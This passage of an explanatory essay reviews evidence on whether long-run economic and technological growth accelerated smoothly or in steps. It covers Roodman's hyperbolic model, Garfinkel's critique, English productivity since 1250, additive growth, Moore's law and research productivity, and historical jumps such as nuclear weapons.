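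The third omission is the limited supply of energy and other natural resources. Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up resources that renew slowly. Output began to explode as before, but the growth soon exhausted the resources and output fell to zero. The same feedback that produces a boom can produce a collapse. Roodman takes the infinity as a warning that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Output might crash, or it might still increase enormously, in which case he considers AI the most plausible cause.

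### Where each model misses

The table compares average growth in Roodman's output series with the growth each fitted model implies, in percent a year. For Roodman's model, the implied figure is the growth rate, excluding random shocks, at the midpoint between starting and final output on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Growth in the series | Hanson's modes | Roodman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
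| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

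Hanson's figures for 1800 to 2000 are probably somewhat too high, because the series he used appears to include the 0.7 percentage points a year that De Long added to growth to account for better goods.

Neither model explains the first millennium CE, when growth was slower than in the millennium before it. For that period, Hanson's constant farming rate is too high by a factor of two and Roodman's curve by a factor of four. Roodman's curve is then too low from 1820 to 1970 and too high afterwards.

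When Roodman tested the model's forecasts against later data, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so only 5% of them produced more. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those simulations accounted for the earlier speed-up. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. For the four data points since 1990, output was at low percentiles of the simulations.

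Recent growth is a problem for both models. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1970 and has grown more slowly since. At the output level of 2019, Roodman's curve implies growth of about 7% a year, but output grew by only 2.9% that year. The median singularity date of 2047 therefore requires growth to more than double soon and return to the curve. If growth instead accelerated smoothly from 3% a year, with the same B, the singularity would be about 60 years away. Hanson's preferred model implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, but it took 19. De Long's adjustment for quality would shorten that only to about 16.

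Roodman's model also works much better for total output than for output per person. When he fitted it to average world income, B rose to about 1.7, and the median simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE reached infinity before 6600 BCE. A single accelerating variable can hardly stay near subsistence level for ten thousand years and then rise steeply within a few centuries. Total output looks smoother partly because it combines population, which rose early, with income, which rose late.

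One version of the model, fitted to data going back a million years, gave the human economy only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but Roodman says the model is surely incomplete. For example, it applies the same constants before and after the emergence of language, which may have changed how ideas spread.

### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found almost no evidence that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which Roodman also used, all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

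Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which researchers use to estimate how many people lived in a region. These counts often show isolated bursts of population growth at different times in different places, which researchers tend to link to the start of intensive farming. This looks more like a series of local steps than one smooth acceleration. But Christiano distrusts the counts because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the counts are useless for settling this question.

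Garfinkel's case for a break rests on how different the pre-industrial economy was. Most people farmed, energy came mainly from plants and muscles, and organised research played almost no part in growth. In modern times, some poor countries have grown rapidly once they removed bad institutions or other obstacles. Garfinkel suggests that pre-industrial economies had many such obstacles, and that growth surged when several of them disappeared within a few centuries. He also thinks that Kremer's model overstates the role of invention. Much early growth came from clearing land and from spreading crops and animals that people already had, which would weaken the loop between population and ideas.

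Roodman replied that Garfinkel's standard was too strict. A growth rate proportional to size means B = 1, but any B above zero leads to a singularity, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The correction is fair, but the early data still don't show that B is above zero, since the range of Garfinkel's estimate from population before 1700 includes zero.

Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are unreliable, and that a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 could matter a great deal. In the series Roodman uses, population grew by 0.037% a year before the year 1 and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. Raising only the estimate for the year 1, from 168 million to 252 million, changes these rates to 0.041% and 0.037%, which removes the acceleration.

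He thought this should move people back towards what they would have believed without evidence from those centuries, which in his case was continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up over the longest periods, and it kept speeding up after 1500, where the data are better. He also objected that the idea of two sharp revolutions comes from the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

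Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries, and reaching different countries at different times, would also look like acceleration after 1500. Christiano then asked why so many features of the economy would have changed together, since independent changes at scattered dates would have sped up growth gradually. Garfinkel thought some changes had set off others, but admitted that the accounts of how this happened are not fully satisfying. He claimed only that a break was at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

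Roodman's statistics cannot settle this dispute, because the exponential model they firmly reject assumes a single growth rate for the whole period since 10,000 BCE, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel defends. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he lacks a simple theory that would produce them in the way that the growth equation produces a hyperbola.

### What holds on either reading

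By Roodman's figures, world output grew 250-fold in the roughly 11,700 years before 1700 and another 185-fold in the 319 years after. The average doubling time fell from about 1,500 years to 42. Even if true output in 10,000 BCE was a tenth of his estimate, the earlier doubling time would still be about 1,000 years. Growth rates can therefore change greatly, whether gradually or in steps.

A history of steps doesn't make further acceleration unlikely. In Hanson's fit, output doubled 8.9 times during hunting, and the shift to farming then halved the doubling time 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times during farming, and the shift to industry halved the doubling time 7.2 times. Averaged over whole modes, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9. Roodman notes that if such steps continued, they too would lead to a singularity. Garfinkel's version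 has only one transition, which gives no reason to expect another.

The evidence that growth could accelerate again is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Hanson's preferred dates for a new growth mode had already passed when he published them, and adding 19 years of data moved Roodman's median date by 16 years.

The two readings imply different causes for any future acceleration. The hyperbolic reading depends on higher output leading to more people, and so more ideas. That link broke when birth rates fell. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas get harder to find, growth without this link should be roughly steady, as it has been since 1880, and that restoring the link could make growth accelerate again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains the long acceleration and the later steady growth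 in a similar way.

In Hanson's view, the next mode would begin as a small part of the economy that already grows much faster than the rest. He gives scientific journals as a possible example from the last transition. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. But fast-growing sectors are common, and nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

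## The Industrial Revolution and the steady growth that followed

Estimates of world output before 1700 are too rough to show whether growth sped up gradually or in steps. England's records are much better, and those of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. England was also the first country to industrialise, so these records cover the transition.

Wages alone are a poor guide to technological progress. Real wages in England rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, mainly because plague had killed so many people that each survivor had more land to work.

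### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the effects of plague from those of better methods. They estimate total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. In its simplest form, their method uses one equation:

w = φ + a − α·l

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. Because the amount of land is fixed, wages fall as the number of workers rises, and α measures how steeply. Given wages, population and α, we can calculate productivity as the residual.

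To estimate α, the team used the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a new law was holding wages down. They estimated an α of 0.7, which means that a 1% rise in population lowers wages by about 0.7%.

Between 1300 and 1450, the population fell by half and wages rose. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not improved, since otherwise the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above what they had previously been for a population of that size.

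The team's statistical model lets average productivity growth change twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date for the earlier change is 1600. The table shows estimated growth in percent per decade, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
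| With capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With land also losing importance after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Before steam power, most energy came from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land. Between 1700 and 1850, energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold, and nearly all the increase came from coal. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760, although labour and capital were growing very fast. The team infers from this that the importance of land in production had fallen by roughly half by 1860.

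The Industrial Revolution looks much smaller if the estimate allows for land becoming less important. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had mattered as much as before, wages should have fallen sharply, and only a huge rise in productivity could explain why they rose instead. If land mattered less, a smaller rise is enough. Productivity growth then increases by a factor of 2.5 around 1810, compared with about five in the simpler versions. Both versions describe the same history, but the simpler ones count the switch to coal as productivity growth.

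The estimates have also changed as the method developed. In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues put growth at 3% per decade from 1600 and 6% from 1770. The published version gives almost the same figures if adjusted for evidence that people worked more days per year after 1600.

A rival series by the economic historian Gregory Clark differs much more. It implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and could not explain the swings in his results except as measurement error. The best-known version of his series also contained a mistake that created a false drop of more than a fifth in the 1540s. Another estimate, for farming alone, shows productivity rising by 162% between 1500 and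 1850, which makes the lack of any overall rise in Clark's series harder to believe.

This evidence doesn't rule out a slow acceleration before 1600. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which would correspond to productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade, well within the range for England. The model also assumes that average growth is constant between its two breaks, so it can estimate when steps occurred but doesn't test whether a smooth curve fits better. In the simplest version, growth rose slightly, from 3.2% per decade in 1600 to 1640 to 4.2% in 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% in 1680 to 1810, which is consistent with either steps or a smooth curve.

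The date of 1600 is more informative about causes. It is almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, on one influential account, made property secure enough for growth to begin. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, including the sale of monastery land under Henry VIII, the spread of printing and literacy, and foreign trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. But the date is too uncertain to rule out 1688, since the simplest version of their model gives a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later.

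Kremer's model assumes that population quickly absorbs any gain in income. But estimates from English data suggest that population took 115 or 356 years, depending on the version of the model used, to recover half of its losses after a plague. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages high for centuries before population caught up, which may explain the golden ages of ancient Rome and Song China. Productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold given land's importance to production before industrialization, and 18-fold given its reduced importance in 1860.

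### How a gradual cause can have a sudden effect

England's slow start and later take-off could have had the same cause. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 2000), the best-known example of unified growth theory, tries to explain the long stagnation, the take-off and the later fall in birth rates with a single model, without an outside event to set off each change.

In Galor and Weil's model, as in Kremer's, a larger population produces more new ideas. Galor and Weil add the choices of parents, who have limited time and decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Schooling has little economic value when farming methods stay the same for generations, because children can learn all they need by watching their parents. It becomes more valuable when methods change quickly, because what the parents know goes out of date and schooling helps children judge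 new methods.

Parents in the model therefore provide no education until technological progress passes a certain speed. Above that speed, they provide more education as progress gets faster, and educated children later speed up progress.

An invented example shows what happens as population grows. Suppose parents start to educate their children once technology improves by more than 2% per generation, and an educated generation adds 10 percentage points to that rate.

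| Progress due to population size alone | Education | Total progress per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No | 0.5% |
| 1.5% | No | 1.5% |
| 1.9% | No | 1.9% |
| 2.1% | Yes | 12.1% |

For centuries, the only visible change is that progress speeds up very slightly. Then population growth adds another 0.2 percentage points, and progress becomes about six times as fast. In Galor and Weil's model, education rises gradually once it begins to rise, so the take-off takes several generations, but it is still far larger than the change in population that set it off.

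In the second and third rows, the outcome also depends on history. If people in the second row already had schools, progress would be 11.5% per generation, which is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. The same population could therefore either stay stagnant or keep growing fast. A lucky shock could move it from stagnation to fast growth before population growth made the change inevitable, though Galor and Weil don't pursue this possibility.

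The value of education also explains the later fall in birth rates. While people are close to subsistence, faster progress mainly lets them afford more children. Once they are richer, it mainly leads them to have fewer children and educate each one more. Western Europe went through roughly these stages. Its output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, and in both periods population growth absorbed about two thirds of the increase. Between 1929 and 1990, population growth absorbed only a fifth.

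The threshold here is the point at which a feedback loop reaches its critical strength. Growth then accelerates for a while and settles at a faster steady rate if population stops growing. Progress would keep speeding up if population kept growing, and would slow down if it shrank. Galor and Weil don't firmly predict which will happen.

The theory shows that an abrupt take-off can have a gradual cause, but it explains the timing much less well. Galor and Weil describe the general shape of each relationship and do not estimate the critical population. Mass schooling also came too late to have caused the rise in productivity growth around 1600, or most of the rise around 1810. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of school, compared with 9.1 years for those born around 1900. The earlier spread of literacy might have played a similar role to the one schooling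 has in the theory.

### More researchers but no faster growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. At that rate it doubles about every 41 years and rises 29-fold in two centuries. Other countries, such as Japan, have grown faster at times, but mostly while catching up with existing technology. For most of this period the United States was at or near the technological frontier, where growth depends on new ideas.

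Far more people now work on new ideas than in 1820, so growth might have been expected to speed up. The economist Charles Jones drew attention to this puzzle in 1995. His answer, known as semi-endogenous growth theory, starts from an equation for technology:

dA/dt = R·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, as computers help chemists. If φ is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones.

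Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R/A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number should double growth, but it hasn't. If φ is below 1, the number of researchers must keep rising to hold growth steady, at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. For technology to grow by 1% a year, the number of researchers must grow by 0.5% a year if φ is 0.5, by 1% if φ is zero and by 2% if φ is −1.

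In semi-endogenous growth theory, growth stays steady because the rising number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. The theory is called "semi" endogenous because research produces the growth, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers can increase, and therefore on population growth.

Roodman objects that US population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in output per person has not fallen to match. A country can make up for slower population growth by putting a larger share of its people into research, but that share can't rise forever. It would also be a coincidence if the two trends had offset each other so closely for two hundred years. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce a constant rate only when economists build it in, whereas acceleration follows easily because many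 people can use the same idea.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Growth at the frontier may never have been exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If US total factor productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1% sixty years later, because the same amount was being added to a larger total. On this view, the slowdown that has worried economists for decades is the result of measuring linear growth in percentages.

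Philippon fitted additive and exponential growth to the years 1947 to 1983 and used both fits to forecast the years up to 2019. Both fitted the early years about equally well, but the additive forecast stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential one was much too high. With his increment of 0.0245 a year, a straight line that starts at 1 in 1947 reaches 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential with the same values in 1947 and 1983 reaches 3.54 in 2019.

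He then repeated the exercise with US data back to 1890, updating the trend every year. The exponential model's forecast errors were about 25% larger than the additive model's at ten years and 44% larger at twenty. The additive model also did better in each of the 23 countries he examined. Productivity in Taiwan and Thailand followed roughly straight lines even during their economic "miracles".

Year-to-year swings in US productivity growth provide separate evidence. In percentage terms, growth was about three times as volatile before the Second World War as afterwards, which has puzzled economists, but in absolute terms the swings were about equally large in both periods.

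Over long stretches of history, however, the increment occasionally changes. Philippon finds one such break in 130 years of US data, around 1930, and links it to the large-scale use of electricity. In Britain, he finds that output per person started growing sometime between 1650 and 1700 and that the increment rose around 1830. Those dates are a few decades later than the ones Bouscasse and colleagues found for productivity, as expected if population growth absorbed much of the early gain.

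Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea more formally (this Jones is Callum Jones, not Charles). They compared how much probability each model had assigned to the productivity levels that occurred ten years later, and updated the odds between the models accordingly. Data up to about 1960 were inconclusive, partly because the larger increments after 1930 looked like exponential growth. By 2022, nearly all the probability was on the additive model, even when the starting odds strongly favoured the exponential one. The exponential model still did worse when its growth rate was allowed to drift or jump. The claim about other countries is slightly weaker than Philippon's earlier one, since the additive model now wins in most of the 23 instead of all of them.

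Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not reject models in which productivity grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. The result also depends on how productivity is measured. When US figures count better education as an input, productivity has grown more slowly in recent decades than even a linear trend would predict.

If productivity grows additively, incomes would rise by larger and larger amounts, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, which raise output further. If capital's share of output is 30%, as Philippon assumes, output per hour is proportional to A^1.43, where A is productivity, so doubling productivity multiplies output per hour by 2.7. The percentage growth rate of incomes would still drift towards zero.

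By the same formula, growth in output per hour would have fallen from 3.5% a year in 1947 to 1.3% in 2019. A growth rate that jumps at each break and then declines can still average 1.7% over two centuries, so the rate may have varied a good deal around that average.

### What would separate the two explanations

These forecasting tests are strong evidence that US productivity has not grown at a constant percentage rate since the war. They are much weaker evidence against Charles Jones's theory, which predicts a constant rate only if research effort also grows at a constant rate. If φ is zero and the number of researchers stays the same, his equation produces additive growth, with technology improving by the same amount every year.

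Jones and colleagues infer from their results that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. But that follows only if research effort has been roughly constant, and measured effort has risen. If effort and productivity both tripled, and productivity rose by equal increments each year, then φ would be −1, meaning that new ideas were getting harder to find quite quickly.

Better data on research could show whether Charles Jones or the strictly additive model is right. According to Jones, more research makes the increments larger than they would otherwise be, whereas in the additive model the increment changes only in rare breaks, which Philippon associates with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. But formal research spending covers only part of what people do to innovate, and most countries have no figures from before the Second World War. Estimates of φ based on such data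 are unstable.

### Two centuries without acceleration

Steady growth at the frontier counts against the idea that higher output always brings faster growth. If growth in US output per person had risen with the level of output per person according to Roodman's exponent of 0.55, a 29-fold increase in that level would have made growth more than six times as fast. Roodman estimated the exponent for total world output, so this is not a direct test of his model. But total US output doesn't show acceleration either. Adding population growth to the average per-person growth of 1.7% gives total growth of about 4.6% a year in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s.

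World output growth accelerated until the middle of the twentieth century, but much of that acceleration came from the demographic transition and from more countries adopting industrial technology. Both could have sped up world growth without the technological frontier advancing faster and faster.

Roodman replies that, without a natural explanation, steady growth may turn out to be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. Two hundred years is short compared with the 12,000 years in his data, but it includes a lot of growth. US output per person doubled almost five times in that period, while total world output doubled only about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700.

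Charles Jones's equation can explain both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth. In Kremer's simple model, population rises with the cube of technology, A. If the number of researchers, R, does too, the growth rate R/A^(1−φ) becomes proportional to A^(2+φ), which rises as technology improves unless φ is −2 or lower. The acceleration ends once higher incomes no longer lead to more people. The steady growth of the last two centuries is therefore a good reason not to project the hyperbola forward unchanged, but it doesn't show that the feedback between population and technology was absent before.

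If growth is additive, almost all of the past acceleration came from the breaks, which supports the view that growth rose in steps. Three breaks are too few to predict a fourth. The gap between breaks shrank from roughly 155 years to 100, and if it had shrunk again in the same proportion, the next break would have come around 1995. But in the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the US increment has fluctuated around the same level since 1950.

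## Computer chips and other technologies

Better machines help researchers only indirectly across a whole economy, but they help more directly in the chip industry, where engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous one. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a post on steve.blog, the investor Steve Jurvetson describes how computers lead to better design software and better control of manufacturing, and so to better computers. This feedback makes chips the closest historical case of a technology that helps to improve itself. The match with AI is imperfect because people still did the research, using computers only as tools.

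### Moore's law and Kurzweil's curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Both versions of this prediction, known as Moore's law, describe exponential growth.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made a stronger claim, that growth in computing power was itself speeding up. He measures how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, which lets him include the mechanical calculators and vacuum-tube machines that came before chips. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, adds that customers buy computation, not transistors. On a logarithmic chart, Kurzweil's points curve slightly upwards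 instead of forming a straight line. He reads this as double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially.

He derived this kind of growth in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to one of his books. Suppose that computers get faster in proportion to what people know, and that faster computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed. If W is the stock of knowledge, N the resources spent on computing and c a constant, then:

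dW/dt = c·N·W

If N is fixed, this loop produces ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil gets double exponential growth by assuming that N also grows exponentially along with the economy. The acceleration in his equation therefore comes from rising spending and would end if spending levelled off.

One popular illustration of accelerating progress is consistent with a constant growth rate. A contributor to the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) remarked that it had taken ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that computing was now adding another million every day. Anything that doubles once a year will eventually grow that fast. When $1,000 buys 365 million instructions per second, the next doubling adds an average of a million a day.

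*Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, estimates that the computation a dollar buys rose a billionfold in four decades, and forecasts another billionfold rise in the following 25 years. This forecast requires growth to accelerate. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so the doubling time would have to fall from 16 months to 10.

### A test on six technologies

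Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, checked whether such growth rates had risen. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, covering both performance and cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-breaking machines, so gaps in the data on ordinary ones mattered less.

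They fitted the growth equation in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to y^B, allowing for correlated errors in neighbouring years, which simpler fits ignore. In all six series, B was above zero by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times had shortened.

Nagy and colleagues then compared this hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of exponentials joined at a single date. After a penalty for extra adjustable parameters, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. All these differences were too small to show which curve fits best. The three curves nearly coincide over the period with data and diverge widely afterwards, and the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be of much use.

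Progress in information technology therefore sped up over the long run, but the data do not show whether it did so smoothly or in one step. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own figures for computing speed, found a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues were wary of such breaks because, if the record contains two trends, a third could begin at any time, which makes the fit a poor basis for forecasts.

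Even a perfect hyperbola would not prove that computers had sped up their own development, because Nagy and colleagues derive the same curve without any feedback in an appendix. They assume that an innovation is ready only when the last of many requirements is in place, and that its cost depends on how surprisingly early it arrives. If there is a latest possible date for the innovation, its cost falls towards zero as that date approaches, and performance goes to infinity.

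Later work has given little support to continued acceleration. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules performed almost equally well because production had usually grown exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years, for example, both rules predict the same costs. It is therefore hard to tell from cost data whether a technology improves through background research over time or because manufacturers learn from making more of it.

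Chip density, the best-known part of the loop, has grown even more steadily. It doubled about every two years from 1971 until at least the mid-2010s, with no sign of the rate rising. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's claim about computation per dollar, which also depends on prices and transistor speed.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Jurvetson was struck by how little the Great Depression and the world wars disturbed Kurzweil's curve, and concluded that innovation in computing proceeds independently of the economy. But a steady output can hide a rapidly growing input. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that input. (The Jones here is Charles Jones, whose growth theory makes steady growth depend on a rising number of researchers.)

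They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives how many such workers the money could have hired.

For chips, they assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which with continuous compounding means doubling every two years. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The 2020 journal version gives the same headline figure.

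The multiple depends on which spending counts. The rise was 8-fold when the team counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader count. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth, since the firm accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Nagy and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, which would mean it quadruples in the time density takes to rise eightfold.

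The pattern was similar in other fields. The table shows how research effort and research productivity changed, using crop yields, the number of new drug approvals, and years of life saved for heart disease.

| Field | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
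| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Research productivity did not fall in every case. For cotton, it rose slightly if the count included research on pests and weeds. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Among US companies listed on the stock market, research productivity fell for more than 85% of those sampled. Nintil, a research blog, mentions a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

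Chip research productivity fell quickly, but chips had the mildest diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found. The research effort needed to keep chip density growing at the same rate rose only about 15% with each doubling of density. For the whole US economy, by their estimate, each doubling of productivity makes further percentage growth about ten times harder. The total effort needed for chips still rose greatly because density doubled more than 21 times in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify the growing expense.

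These results depend on treating percentage growth as the natural measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, questions the expectation that doubling an already enormous density should take no more people than the first doubling did. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and by 2014 each researcher was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a given area of chip as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

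In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They matched patents to Census records of US firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% received about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by the end. The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth didn't weaken, but growth from other sources did. The team acknowledges that patents cover only some ideas. If they are right, the economy-wide slowdown may have less to do with a shortage of new ideas than with what happens to ideas once they are found. Whether or not they are right, the research cost of each doubling of chip density rose.

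### How a feedback loop can leave growth steady

The measured 18-fold fall in research productivity already includes any help from better computers, because tools that let the same people achieve more would raise productivity. Chip research must therefore have become more than 18 times harder.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of density gave researchers tools that made them 10% more productive. After 43 years of Moore's law, each researcher would be about 8 times as productive as in 1971. With 18 times as many researchers, the industry would be doing about 140 times as much effective research. Since density still grew by 35% a year, each percentage point of growth would now take about 140 times as much effective research as it did in 1971.

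That is about 26% more difficulty with each doubling. Better tools offset part of the increase, and a growing workforce offset the rest. The next table shows what would happen if the workforce stopped growing and difficulty kept rising at that pace, for three sizes of the gain from tools. The first doubling takes two years in every case.

| Productivity gain from tools, per doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
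|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 40 years |
| 26% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 40% | 9 months | 13 years |

The same loop operates in every row. With a gain of 10%, progress is faster than it would be without the loop, but it still slows down. At 26%, the gain exactly cancels the rising difficulty, and growth is steady. At 40%, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years. In the actual chip industry, research productivity fell despite the tools, so the gain from tools must have been too small to keep Moore's law going without more researchers.

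Chip density also didn't grow as Kurzweil's equation suggests. In that equation, the growth rate is proportional to the resources spent, so 18 times the research effort should have made density grow 18 times as fast.

### Looking for sudden jumps

The step in Nagy and colleagues' joined exponentials is a change in the growth rate, but some technologies have jumped far ahead of their past trend all at once. From 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. Its *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) describes the investigation, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 or 38 trends (the post gives both numbers).

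The researchers measured each jump by how many extra years of progress it represented at the old pace. To estimate that pace, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, whichever seemed to fit better. If a machine brought 51 years of progress at the old pace in a single year, the jump was about 50 years. They called a jump "large" if it was more than a century, and "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

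Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Another five produced robust jumps worth 10 to 100 years of progress. A further 48 produced jumps of at least 10 years, but the underlying trends were too unclear for these jumps to be remarkable.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same amount of TNT to twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015) similarly estimates about 6,000 years. If the earlier trend were linear rather than exponential, the same jump would equal about three million years of progress, so the measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed trend.

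Several things made this jump possible. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. As soon as they understood that a bomb was possible, it was worth a huge investment, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. With less than the critical amount of material, the reaction dies out instead of producing a smaller explosion.

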